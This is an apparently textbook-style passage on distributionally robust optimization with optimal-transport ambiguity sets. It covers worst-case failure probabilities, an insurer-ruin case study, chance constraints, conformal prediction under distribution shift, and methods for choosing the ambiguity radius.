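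The argument also gives $\lambda^*$ a meaning. Where the curve $I(\delta)$ is smooth, $\lambda^*$ is its slope, the rate at which the worst case rises as the radius grows. In the squared-loss example,

$$I(\delta) = \left(\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{\delta}\right)^2,$$

and the slope at $\delta = 0.02$ is 6. Raising the radius to 0.03 would add at most 0.06 to the worst case, and in fact adds 0.055. The curve is much steeper near zero. A radius of 0.0002 already raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.52, about a hundred times the budget spent, because under a squared cost very short moves are almost free. A small radius does not by itself mean a small effect.

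### Combining transport with likelihood ratios

A transport ball treats every change in a distribution as movement, but some real changes are easier to describe as reweighting. In the earlier scanner example, the second hospital has a larger share of noisy scans, which is a change in likelihoods, and those scans have noise of 3.1 instead of 3, which is a change in outcomes. KL divergence is infinite here, and the transport cost counts each extra noisy scan as a clean scan moved all the way to 3.1.

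Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, put both kinds of change into one ambiguity set. They attach a nonnegative weight $w$ to each outcome $v$ and define the ground cost on pairs $(v, w)$. In the simplest case, every weight starts at 1. A plan can move an outcome, change its weight, or do both. The loss of a pair is its weight times the loss of its outcome. The weights must average 1 so that the total probability stays 1.

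The analyst can require the weights to average 1 either overall or separately for each original data point. If the condition applies only overall, reweighting can shift probability from one data point to another. If it applies to each point, every point keeps its share of the probability, and the plan can only move that share to other outcomes. The ground cost also controls which changes are allowed. If moving outcomes has infinite cost, the set depends only on likelihood ratios. If changing weights has infinite cost, the set is an ordinary transport ball.

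Blanchet and colleagues prove a strong duality theorem for the combined sets and derive versions that a computer can solve. The extra flexibility of these sets means the analyst must also decide how much reweighting is as bad as a given amount of movement. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (2026) studies duality for ambiguity sets with conditional constraints of this kind.

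## The worst probability of failure

Many questions about risk concern a single bad event, such as an insurer's ruin, a collision or a missed diagnosis. Let $A$ be the set of outcomes in which the event happens, and let the loss equal 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. The expected loss is then the probability of $A$, and the duality theorem of the last section applies as long as $A$ contains its boundary. The worst-case probability of $A$ is the baseline probability of a larger event.

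### The enlarged event

Write $c(x, A)$ for the least cost of moving a unit of probability from $x$ into $A$, which is zero if $x$ is already there. At a price of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, an opponent at a point $x$ outside $A$ can move to the nearest failure and net $1 - \lambda c(x, A)$, or stay put and net 0. The duality formula becomes

$$\sup_{T_c(P,Q) \le \delta} Q(A) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\delta + \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ \max\left(0,\ 1 - \lambda c(X, A)\right) \right] \right\}.$$

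Every unit of probability that arrives in $A$ raises the failure probability by the same amount, wherever it came from. The opponent should therefore move the nearest points first. Moving every point within cost $u$ of $A$ into $A$ costs

$$h(u) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ c(X, A)\, \mathbf{1}\{c(X, A) \le u\} \right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Now raise $u$ from zero until $h(u) = \delta$, and call that value $u^*$. The plan has used up the budget, and the probability in $A$ has risen to $P(c(X, A) \le u^*)$. To see that no other plan does better, put $\lambda = 1/u^*$ into the dual objective:

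$$\frac{\delta}{u^*} + P(c(X, A) \le u^*) - \frac{h(u^*)}{u^*} = P(c(X, A) \le u^*).$$

By weak duality this is an upper bound for every plan, and the greedy plan attains it. So $u^* = 1/\lambda^*$, and the result is Theorem 3 of Blanchet and Murthy:

$$\sup_{T_c(P,Q) \le \delta} Q(A) = P\!\left( c(X, A) \le \frac{1}{\lambda^*} \right).$$

If the transport cost of moving all the probability into $A$ is at most $\delta$, the worst-case probability is 1. If the baseline has positive probability at exactly the critical distance, $h$ can jump past $\delta$, and the worst plan then moves only as much of that probability as keeps the total transport cost within $\delta$.

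For example, let $X$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$, let failure mean $X \ge 1$, and take the ground cost $|x - y|$ with $\delta = 0.005$. The baseline probability of failure is 0, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to the single point 1. The points within $u$ of failure fill the top $u$ of the interval and lie $u/2$ from failure on average, so $h(u) = u^2/2$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $u^* = 0.1$. The enlarged event is $X \ge 0.9$, so the worst-case probability of failure is 10%.

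The worst case over a KL ball of any finite radius is still 0, because the baseline gives failure no probability. In general, the KL worst case depends on the event only through its baseline probability. Two machines that each fail 0.1% of the time get the same KL bound, even if one normally runs close to its limit and the other far below it. Their transport bounds differ, because how fast $h$ grows depends on how much probability lies near failure.

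In the uniform example, the worst-case probability is $\sqrt{2\delta}$, so a radius a hundred times smaller still allows a failure rate of 1%. A system that often comes close to failure can be very sensitive to small shifts even if it has never failed.

### An insurer's ruin

Blanchet and Murthy apply the theorem to the insurer of the first section. The firm starts with a reserve $u$, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random, one per unit of time on average. Premiums exceed expected claims by a safety loading of 10%, and the horizon is $T = 100$. Claim sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces enormous claims. The chance of a claim larger than $x$ is $x^{-2.2}$ for $x \ge 1$. Blanchet and Murthy estimate the first two moments using only a sample of claims. The baseline replaces the claims process with a Brownian motion that has those moments.

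The points of the space are now whole paths. The distance between two paths is roughly the largest gap between them at any time, after shifting times slightly so that jumps can line up, and the ground cost is the square of this distance. The smallest change that ruins a solvent path is to lower all of it by the smallest reserve it ever reaches. Enlarging the ruin event therefore has the same effect as cutting the starting reserve from $u$ to a smaller $\tilde{u}$. The worst-case ruin probability at $u$ is the Brownian ruin probability at $\tilde{u}$, which has a closed formula.

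Blanchet and Murthy set the radius $\delta$ by bounding the transport cost by the cost of a coupling that Khoshnevisan published in 1993. The coupling runs a Brownian path until it has dropped by exactly the size of the next observed claim from its highest point since the last claim. It records the claim there and starts again, and a time change turns the record into a claims process with the right distribution. The average squared distance over many simulated pairs of paths estimates the cost, and a confidence interval for that average gives $\delta$.

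The confidence interval is the weakest step because it relies on the central limit theorem, which in its usual form needs a finite variance. With a tail exponent of 2.2, squared claims have a finite mean but an infinite variance. The same is true of the squared distances, because a Brownian path has no jumps and its distance from a path with a jump is therefore at least half the size of the jump. Much of the true transport cost comes from rare claims that a sample can easily miss, so the nominal confidence level is not trustworthy here.

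The table gives the results. The reference value approximates the true ruin probability and becomes exact as the reserve grows, so the comparison is less reliable in the top rows, where the reserve is smaller.

| Reserve $u$ | Effective reserve $\tilde{u}$ | Robust bound | Brownian estimate ÷ reference | Robust bound ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.23 | 0.2294 | 3.32 | 14.71 |
| 100 | 50.78 | 0.0488 | 0.107 | 12.28 |
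| 150 | 62.76 | 0.0184 | $2.52 \times 10^{-4}$ | 10.65 |
| 200 | 69.40 | 0.0102 | $5.35 \times 10^{-8}$ | 10.80 |
| 250 | 74.29 | 0.0065 | $1.15 \times 10^{-12}$ | 10.98 |

At a reserve of 250, the Brownian estimate is about a trillionth of the reference value, while the robust bound is 11 times the reference. The enlargement also grows with the reserve, from about 22 in the first row to 176 in the last. When ruin is remote, very little baseline probability lies near it, so the same budget can move probability into ruin from much further away.

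The bound tracks the reference partly because of the choice of ground cost. Moving a typical path to ruin has a transport cost of about $u^2$, so a budget of $\delta$ is always enough to ruin a fraction of roughly $\delta/u^2$ of paths. As the reserve $u$ grows, the bound therefore falls roughly as $u^{-2}$, while the true probability falls as $u^{-2.2}$. With plain distance as the ground cost, the bound would fall only as $u^{-1}$. If the exponent in the ground cost were 2.2 or more, the true claims process would be infinitely far from the baseline, and no finite radius would cover it.

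KL divergence cannot support this calculation, because no KL ball around a Brownian baseline contains the insurer's actual claims process. At a reserve of 250, a KL radius of about 0.016 is enough to raise the ruin probability from its Brownian value to the reference value, but no amount of claims data could justify that radius.

### What a bound ten times too high is worth

Suppose a regulator wants the probability of ruin to be at most 1%. Blanchet and Murthy report that this requires a reserve of at least 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the robust bound. The Brownian figure seems to be nearer 70, since their table gives a Brownian ruin probability of 1.02% at a reserve of 69.40. They compare the increase with the "hysteria factor" of 3 or 4 by which insurers commonly inflate premiums or capital when they distrust a model. The robust bound replaces that rule of thumb with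 a calculation. Under the Brownian model, an insurer can make ruin arbitrarily unlikely by raising premiums alone, but under the robust bound it also needs a large initial reserve, because a few huge claims can arrive before the premiums have accumulated.

Whether the extra capital is well spent depends on the target. Dividing the robust bound by its ratio gives the reference probability, which is about 1.6% at a reserve of 50 and 0.4% at 100. The reference probability therefore crosses 1% between those reserves, close to the Brownian requirement, so at a 1% target most of the extra capital is needed only because the bound is loose. At a 0.1% target, the Brownian formula gives a reserve of about 92, but the reserve needed under the reference is nearly 200. An insurer that trusted the Brownian model would hold less than half of what it needed. The robust bound overstates the requirement, since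 it is still 0.65% at a reserve of 250.

A bound that is ten times too high is a poor basis for precise pricing, but it is useful for checking whether a reported risk of one in a quadrillion could really be one in a thousand. It also helps rule out designs whose safety depends on the exact shape of the baseline's tail.

The same radius can also change a decision. Blanchet and Murthy let the insurer keep a share $b$ of every claim and pay a reinsurer to cover the rest. The reinsurer's loading is 30%, against the insurer's 10%, so reinsurance costs more than the insurer earns on the same claims. The aim is to minimise the expected value of the largest cumulative loss before time $T$. For each $b$, the worst case over the transport ball has a closed form:

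$$\text{worst case} = \text{Brownian value} + b\,\sqrt{m_2\,\delta},$$

where $m_2$ is the second moment of claim sizes. Model risk acts as a charge proportional to the share of claims that the insurer keeps.

Under the Brownian model, the best share for the insurer to keep is 0.66, with an expected maximum loss of 17.63. Under the robust criterion, it is 0.42, with a worst-case value of 28.86, so the reinsured share rises from 34% to 58%. The insurer roughly breaks even on average at 0.66, but at 0.42 it expects to lose about 7% of total expected claims because it pays so much premium to the reinsurer. It accepts this small, nearly certain loss to limit the damage if the Brownian model is wrong.

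### Chance constraints

Engineers often fix an acceptable failure probability $\varepsilon$ first, then look for the cheapest design that meets it. A chance constraint requires the outcome to be safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, trace the idea to the 1950s and say that $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.05 or less. Electricity companies use these constraints to limit the chance that demand exceeds available generation, and supply-chain planners use them to limit the chance of running out of stock.

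The robust version requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in a transport ball. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, work it out for a baseline of $N$ equally weighted data points with a norm as the ground cost. Sort the points by their distances to failure, $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_N$. For any positive radius, the robust constraint holds if and only if

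$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N} d_i \ge \delta,$$

where the last term counts fractionally if $\varepsilon N$ is not a whole number. The left side is the cost of pushing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data into failure, nearest points first.

Suppose a learned braking system completes 1,000 test runs, and engineers record the gap in metres between the stopped car and the obstacle. Two runs end in a collision. The next eight stop with gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8 metres, and the rest stop further away. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the sum covers ten runs and comes to 3.6 metres, so the constraint holds for every radius up to 0.0036 metres. With a radius of 0.002 metres, the opponent can reduce the gaps by a total of 2 metres. This turns the five closest near misses into collisions, along with five-sixths of the probability weight of the sixth, and raises the worst-case collision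 rate from 0.2% to about 0.78%.

The tolerance of 3.6 millimetres is an average over all the runs. If every gap shrank by 3.6 millimetres, there would be no new collisions. The worst case spends the whole budget on the eight safe runs closest to collision and leaves the other 990 unchanged. Whether a real shift would do this bears on the choice of ground cost. If engineers know that no gap can shrink by more than 0.25 metres, only two more runs can fail, and the worst-case probability of failure is 0.4%.

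Likelihood-based balls have the opposite defect. If none of the 1,000 runs had ended in a collision, a KL ball around them would give a worst-case collision rate of zero, because it contains only distributions over the observed runs. Chen and colleagues note that this defect matters most when data are few or have many dimensions.

Robustness adds little to the size of the optimisation problem. For a single linear safety condition, Chen and colleagues' robust formulation has $N + 1$ more continuous variables and $N$ more constraints than the ordinary version, and the same number of binary variables. But the ordinary version is already hard to solve, so practitioners often replace the limit on the probability of failure with a limit on the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases.

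This substitute is safe but can reject acceptable systems. It uses signed distances, so a data point deep inside the failure region adds a negative number to the sum. If the two collisions in the braking example overshot the obstacle by the equivalent of 3 metres each, the sum would drop from 3.6 to −2.4, and the substitute would reject the system at every radius. Chen and colleagues construct a problem that has many acceptable solutions but whose substitute has none, even with unlimited data and a vanishing radius. The two versions agree if none of the data points fails under the best decision.

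### Failure regions of learned systems

The braking calculation needed only a baseline and a distance to failure, not details of how the system works inside. But it treats each gap as a point, so its radius limits how much the gaps can change. Engineers are more likely to know how the inputs might change, for instance because the road is wet or the camera is dirty. To use that knowledge, they need the distance from each input to the nearest input on which the system fails.

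Analysts usually can't compute that distance exactly for a large neural network, but they can still use bounds on it. If a verification method proves that no failure lies within some distance of a test input, using that distance instead of the true one gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case probability. If a search finds a failing input, moving probability there is a permissible transport plan, but there may be closer failures, so the result is only a lower bound. A low result from a search therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst-case probability is low. Leaving a kind of failure out of $A$ can also make the computed bound too low, because it increases the distances to failure or leaves them unchanged.

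The enlargement also depends on the shape of the failure region. Blanchet and Murthy consider an insurer with two lines of business that can transfer only a fraction $\beta$ of one line's reserve to the other. Ruin occurs when $\beta x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ or $x_1 + \beta x_2 \le 0$. The enlarged region has the same shape, but both thresholds rise from 0 to $\sqrt{(1 + \beta^2)/\lambda^*}$. An analyst who trusts the model of one line more than the other can weight the lines differently in the ground cost, which makes the enlargement uneven. The analyst of a learned system with several sensors must likewise decide how to weight each sensor.

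*Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data* (2020) applies the method to model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The controller's chance constraint depends on an empirical distribution, which may approximate the true one poorly, so the controller must satisfy the constraint for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the empirical one.

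### Prediction sets under shift

Conformal prediction avoids the problem of measuring distances between high-dimensional inputs. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. To build the set, it scores each possible label by how badly the label fits the model's prediction. It takes roughly the 90th percentile of the true labels' scores on a held-out calibration set as a threshold $q$, and includes every label that scores at most $q$. The guarantee holds for any model, but only if the new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The set misses the true label when that label's score exceeds $q$, so failure depends on a single number even when the inputs have many dimensions.

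Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ground cost that is 0 for moves no longer than $\varepsilon$ and 1 for longer ones. (This $\varepsilon$ is a distance, unlike the risk level above.) A radius of $\rho$ then lets every point move by up to $\varepsilon$, and a fraction $\rho$ of the probability move anywhere. The cost is not always positive between distinct points, as Blanchet and Murthy require, so Aolaritei and colleagues prove the result directly. If $F(q)$ is the share of baseline scores at or below $q$, then

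$$\text{worst-case coverage} = F(q - \varepsilon) - \rho.$$

The worst probability of failure is again the baseline probability of an enlarged failure event, plus $\rho$. The event grows by $\varepsilon$, and the shift can move a further $\rho$ of probability into it from anywhere on the line. To restore 90% coverage with $\rho = 0.02$, one takes the 92nd percentile of the scores instead of the 90th and adds $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 calibration points, the guaranteed coverage is 89.9%, and a small further adjustment recovers the full 90%. If $\rho$ reaches 10%, no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage, because the shift can make a tenth of the scores arbitrarily high.

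If the score is $k$-Lipschitz, a shift in the inputs and labels with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ produces a shift in the scores with parameters at most $k\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. This reduces a problem about images to one about numbers, but it reintroduces the Lipschitz constant and its weaknesses.

Aolaritei and colleagues test the method on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs). They add random noise of size up to $u$ to every pixel and replace a fraction $p$ of the labels with neighbouring ones, with settings from $p = 1\%$ and $u = 0.25$ to $p = 5\%$ and $u = 1$. Standard conformal prediction loses more coverage as the corruption grows, while the coverage of the robust sets stays above 90%. Another method, based on chi-square divergence, which compares likelihood ratios, also keeps its coverage. Its sets are about as large as the robust sets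 on ImageNet and considerably larger on MNIST.

These results support the method more than they support its guarantee. The Lipschitz constant estimated from the data was too loose to be practical, so Aolaritei and colleagues set $k = 2$ by hand. They also knew $\rho$ directly, because they had introduced the corruption themselves. The rival method's likelihood ratios can also work well once the data are reduced to scores that largely overlap. The advantage of the transport version is that its parameters follow from a description of the corruption, whereas the chi-square radius had to be tuned separately for each setting.

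The third test uses a natural shift in iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife camera photographs whose test images come from camera positions that the training data do not cover. Aolaritei and colleagues try a grid of values for $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, many of which restore 90% coverage. The smallest prediction sets with this coverage contain about 7 of the 182 possible classes. But finding those values required the true labels from the new cameras, which a user would not have in advance. Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work.

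Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, try to reduce the shift instead of covering the worst case. They bound the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance between score distributions and split the bound into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. Their method reweights the calibration data and trains the model's internal representation to reduce the bound. On six datasets it reduces the coverage gap to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than a worst-case approach gives. At that gap, a nominal 90% set would contain the true label about 87% of the time.

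## Setting the radius

The bounds so far take the radius as given. A radius can cover sampling error, because the analyst knows a distribution $P$ only through $N$ observations, and it can cover real change between $P$ and the distribution $Q$ on which people use the model. These two jobs need different evidence. Write $P_N$ for the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/N$ on each observation. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so

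$$W_p(P_N, Q) \le W_p(P_N, P) + W_p(P, Q).$$

A Wasserstein ball around the data contains $Q$ if its radius is at least the sum on the right. More scans from the first hospital shrink $W_p(P_N, P)$ towards zero but do not affect $W_p(P, Q)$.

### Covering the true distribution

Suppose for now that nothing changes, so $Q = P$. The most direct way to handle sampling error is to make the ball large enough to contain $P$ with high probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do this with a concentration bound that Fournier and Guillin published in 2014. For data in dimension $m \ge 3$ and a radius $r \le 1$,

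$$\Pr\left\{ W_1(P, P_N) \ge r \right\} \le c_1 \exp\left(-c_2 N r^m\right),$$

where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on the tails of $P$. The bound requires light tails: $\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lVert X \rVert^a)]$ must be finite for some $a > 1$. Bounded data always qualify, but the insurer's Pareto claims do not.

Setting the right side equal to an acceptable failure probability $\alpha$ and solving for $r$ gives

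$$r_N = \left( \frac{\log(c_1/\alpha)}{c_2 N} \right)^{1/m}.$$

With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the ball of this radius contains $P$, so the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the true expected loss. This holds for every decision at once, including one the analyst picked after looking at the data. The sample average loss doesn't have this guarantee, and the decision that minimizes it usually has a higher average loss on new data, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

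Because of the exponent $1/m$, halving the radius takes $2^m$ times as much data. In dimension 10, that is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much. For the MNIST digit images, which have 784 pixels, the factor is $2^{784}$, a number with 237 digits. The table shows how the radius scales, leaving out the constants, with $N^{-1/2}$ for comparison.

| Observations $N$ | $m = 3$ | $m = 10$ | $m = 784$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
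|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.215 | 0.631 | 0.994 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.398 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.251 | 0.983 | 0.001 |

This is the curse of dimensionality, and a better proof cannot remove it. A unit cube in $m$ dimensions can be divided into $N$ small cubes with side $N^{-1/m}$. Even if the sample had one point in each small cube, probability spread evenly over the large cube would still have to move a distance proportional to $N^{-1/m}$ to reach the sample.

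Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using this radius in practice. The constants are loose, so the ball excludes $P$ much less often than $\alpha$ allows. The formula also does not depend on the observed values in the data. The worst-case loss over a ball can exceed the true loss even when $P$ lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or by bootstrapping, which resamples the data.

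### Valid bounds without coverage

The radius needed to bound a loss can be much smaller than the radius needed to cover $P$. Suppose the data have 10 dimensions and the loss is the first coordinate, which has standard deviation 1. The worst case over a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ around $P_N$ shifts every point by $r$ along that coordinate, so the worst-case mean loss is the sample mean plus $r$. This bound falls below the true mean only if the sample mean is too low by more than $r$. With 10,000 observations, a radius of 0.0165 prevents this with 95% probability. A ball that small almost certainly excludes $P$, but most of the difference between $P$ and $P_N$ does not affect the mean of the first coordinate.

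Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, replace coverage of the distribution with coverage of the best parameter. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter that minimises the true expected loss. They ask for a ball that contains at least one distribution under which $\theta^*$ is optimal, whether or not that distribution is $P$. For a convex loss, $\theta$ is optimal under $Q$ when $\mathbb{E}_Q[h(X, \theta)] = 0$, where $h$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameter. The profile function is the least transport cost of making $\theta$ optimal:

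$$R_N(\theta) = \inf\left\{ T_c(Q, P_N) : \mathbb{E}_Q[h(X, \theta)] = 0 \right\}.$$

The ball meets the requirement when $R_N(\theta^*) \le \delta$, so they set $\delta$ to the $1 - \alpha$ quantile of $R_N(\theta^*)$.

When the parameter is a mean, $h(x, \theta) = x - \theta$, and a distribution makes $\theta$ optimal if its mean is $\theta$. Shifting every observation by the same amount achieves this at the lowest transport cost, so with ground cost $|x - y|^p$ the profile function is $|\bar{x} - \theta|^p$, where $\bar{x}$ is the sample mean. If the data have standard deviation 2 and $N = 400$, the sample mean lies within $1.96 \times 2/20 = 0.196$ of the true mean with 95% probability. Under squared cost the radius is therefore $\delta = 0.196^2 \approx 0.038$, the square of the half-width of the usual 95% confidence interval.

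Blanchet and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds much more generally. In any fixed dimension, the radius shrinks as $N^{-p/2}$ in units of transport cost, or $N^{-1/2}$ as a Wasserstein distance. The data must be independent draws, and $h$ must have finite variance at $\theta^*$ and vary smoothly with the data. Moving the data must also be able to change the average of $h$ in every direction, since otherwise no transport plan could make $\theta^*$ optimal. The quantile depends on unknown features of $P$, such as the covariance of $h$, but the analyst can usually estimate them.

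In linear regression, the radius $\delta$ sets the strength of a standard penalty on the coefficients, as a later section explains. For a common version with $d$ predictors and normally distributed errors, the recommended $\sqrt{\delta}$ is proportional to $\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha/2d)/\sqrt{N}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives quantiles of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha = 0.05$, going from 10 predictors to 10,000 raises $\sqrt{\delta}$ by only about 63%. On simulated and real data, the rule performs about as well as cross-validation, without refitting the model for each candidate radius.

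Profile inference has two gaps. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and it concerns the best parameter and the best achievable loss rather than the true loss of every model the analyst might choose. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, addresses both, at the price of stronger assumptions. The main one is a transport-information inequality, which requires a constant $C$ such that

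$$W_p(Q, P) \le \sqrt{C \cdot \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)} \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

For $p = 1$, this holds exactly when the tails of $P$ are about as light as those of a normal distribution. For $p = 2$, the requirement is stricter.

For a single $L$-Lipschitz loss, the inequality with $p = 1$ implies that the true expected loss exceeds the sample average by at most $L\sqrt{Ct/N}$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$. If the loss keeps its steepest slope arbitrarily far out, the worst case over a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ exceeds the sample average by exactly $Lr$. A radius of $\sqrt{Ct/N}$ is therefore enough for the worst case to bound the true expected loss with that probability. For a standard normal distribution in any dimension, $C = 2$, so 10,000 observations and 95% confidence give a radius of about 0.024. Covering a million candidate models at once, with each allowed a millionth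 of the failure probability, raises the radius only to 0.058.

Learning usually involves infinitely many candidates, so Gao also has to limit the complexity of the class of losses. For a smooth family with $d$ parameters, the radius is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ up to a logarithmic factor, and the bound holds for the whole family with a small remainder. The radius again depends on dimension, but now through the number of model parameters and only as a square root. For a network with a million parameters and 100,000 training examples, the radius would still be larger than the spread of the data. Gao's finer measures of complexity reduce or remove the dependence on $d$ in some cases, such as certain linear and kernel models.

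These smaller balls guarantee less than coverage does. A ball that contains $P$ gives a valid bound for any loss, including one chosen later, whereas Gao's guarantee applies only to a class of losses fixed in advance. Those losses must also be Lipschitz for $p = 1$ or have Lipschitz gradients for $p = 2$. The 0-or-1 loss, whose expected value is the probability of failure, satisfies neither condition.

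### Evidence about real change

A sample from the training distribution cannot determine the radius needed to cover a real shift in distribution. Suppose one buyer of the hospital's model has scanners just like the seller's, while another has far noisier ones. The seller's data are the same for both, so any rule that computes a radius from those data gives both buyers the same radius, however many scans the seller collects. That radius has to be large to be valid for the noisier scanners, and large enough to cover the whole space if it must be valid for every conceivable buyer.

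Past shifts are one source of outside evidence for the radius. Suppose the seller has data from 19 other hospitals and measures the transport cost from its own distribution to each of theirs. If the next hospital is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that any ordering of the 20 is equally likely, its transport cost exceeds the largest of the 19 with probability at most 1/20. That largest value is then a 95% radius. With only four past hospitals, the largest value is an 80% radius. Exchangeability fails if the next hospital differs in kind from the earlier ones, for instance because it uses a new type of scanner.

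Measuring those transport costs brings back the curse of dimensionality. Two samples from the same high-dimensional distribution can be far apart, so a measured distance may be mostly sampling error. The distance between two halves of one hospital's data gives a rough estimate of that error. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) uses entropic optimal transport, which smooths the problem by penalizing highly concentrated transport plans. It defines separate measures for shifts in the inputs and shifts in the relation between inputs and labels, and gives estimators for both with finite-sample guarantees. Its DataShifts algorithm uses these estimators to predict a model's error before deployment. The algorithm needs data from the new environment, so it does not bound the error in an environment that nobody has sampled.

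An explicit coupling avoids much of the difficulty. Blanchet and Murthy point out that any coupling of the baseline with the true process gives an upper bound on the transport cost. Their insurance study used simulated paths, but sometimes an experiment can supply the coupling. If 200 patients are scanned on both the old and the new machine, each pair of scans is one draw from a coupling. Suppose the average distance within a pair is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.50. An approximate 95% upper limit on the expected distance is $0.30 + 1.645 \times 0.50/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.36$, which is also an upper limit on $W_1$. With $N$ patients, the error in the average distance shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, however many pixels the scans have.

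The same method suits an example from Zhu and colleagues, in which a pick-and-place policy is transferred to another robotic arm with slightly different dynamics. Engineers can give both arms the same command from the same position and record how far apart they end up. However, paired data cover only the change that the pairing exposes, so scanning the same patients twice gives no information about a hospital whose patients are older.

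Blanchet and Murthy also suggest inferring the radius from earlier decisions. Suppose an insurer and its regulator have negotiated capital requirements several times. For each negotiation, the insurer finds the largest radius at which the agreed capital keeps the worst-case probability of ruin within a fixed limit, such as 1%. It then chooses a quantile of these "implied" values of $\delta$ according to its attitude to risk. In the braking example, the test results met a 1% limit on collisions for every radius up to 0.0036 metres, so that would be the implied radius if those results were the weakest a regulator would accept.

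An implied radius makes new decisions consistent with old ones and turns a vague level of caution into a number people can debate. But it measures how cautious the regulator was, which may reflect bargaining power or a run of quiet years, not how far the distribution is likely to move. Blanchet and Murthy suggest it for further work and do not test it on real negotiations.

In practice, people usually choose the radius by cross-validation, fitting the model with several radii on part of the data and keeping the radius that does best on the rest. A random split draws both parts from the same distribution, so the chosen radius accounts only for sampling error. Holding out a whole hospital at a time tests real shift, but only the differences that exist among those hospitals. The bounds above aim for a radius large enough that the worst-case loss exceeds the true loss. Cross-validation instead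 looks for the radius with the best average performance, which may be too small for that.

### Reading the bound in reverse

When nobody can defend a radius, an analyst can fix an unacceptable level of loss $\tau$ instead and compute the smallest shift that reaches it:

$$S(\tau) = \inf\left\{ T_c(Q, P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \ge \tau \right\}.$$

$S$ gives the transport cost at which the error rate reaches a chosen level, so it is the curve $I(\delta)$ read from the other axis. The hospital classifier's error rate rises from 11.5% to 17.5% at a transport cost of 0.6, so $S(17.5\%) = 0.6$. The 0.0036 metres in the braking example is also a transport cost of this kind.

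The threshold affects which model looks more stable. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 10% that can rise by 10 percentage points per unit of transport cost, and another has an error rate of 14% that can rise by 5. With a threshold of 17%, the first classifier looks more stable because it can reach the threshold at a shift of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the second. With a threshold of 20%, the shifts are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second looks more stable. The application should therefore determine the threshold before anyone compares the models.

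Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, build a stability measure on this idea. They use the outcome-weight pairs described earlier. Moving an input from $x$ to $y$ and changing its weight from 1 to $w$ costs

$$\theta_1\, w\, \lVert x - y \rVert^2 + \theta_2\,(w \log w - w + 1),$$

and changing a label costs infinity. A large $\theta_1$ makes movement expensive, and a large $\theta_2$ makes reweighting expensive. If movement is impossible, the measure reduces to earlier ones by Namkoong and colleagues (2022) and by Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2023).

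A duality theorem again reduces the problem to a search over one number, $h$, which acts as a reward for each unit of loss:

$$S(\tau) = \sup_{h \ge 0} \left\{ h\tau - \theta_2 \log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ \exp\!\left( \frac{\ell_h(X)}{\theta_2} \right) \right] \right\}, \qquad \ell_h(x) = \sup_y \left\{ h f(y) - \theta_1 \lVert x - y \rVert^2 \right\}.$$

The solution also gives the most damaging shift. Each point moves to the $y$ that attains $\ell_h(x)$, and its new weight is proportional to $\exp(\ell_h(x)/\theta_2)$.

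For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues search for $y$ by gradient ascent, which may miss the true maximum. When it does, the computed $\ell_h$ is too small and the stability score is too high, so the model looks safer than it is.

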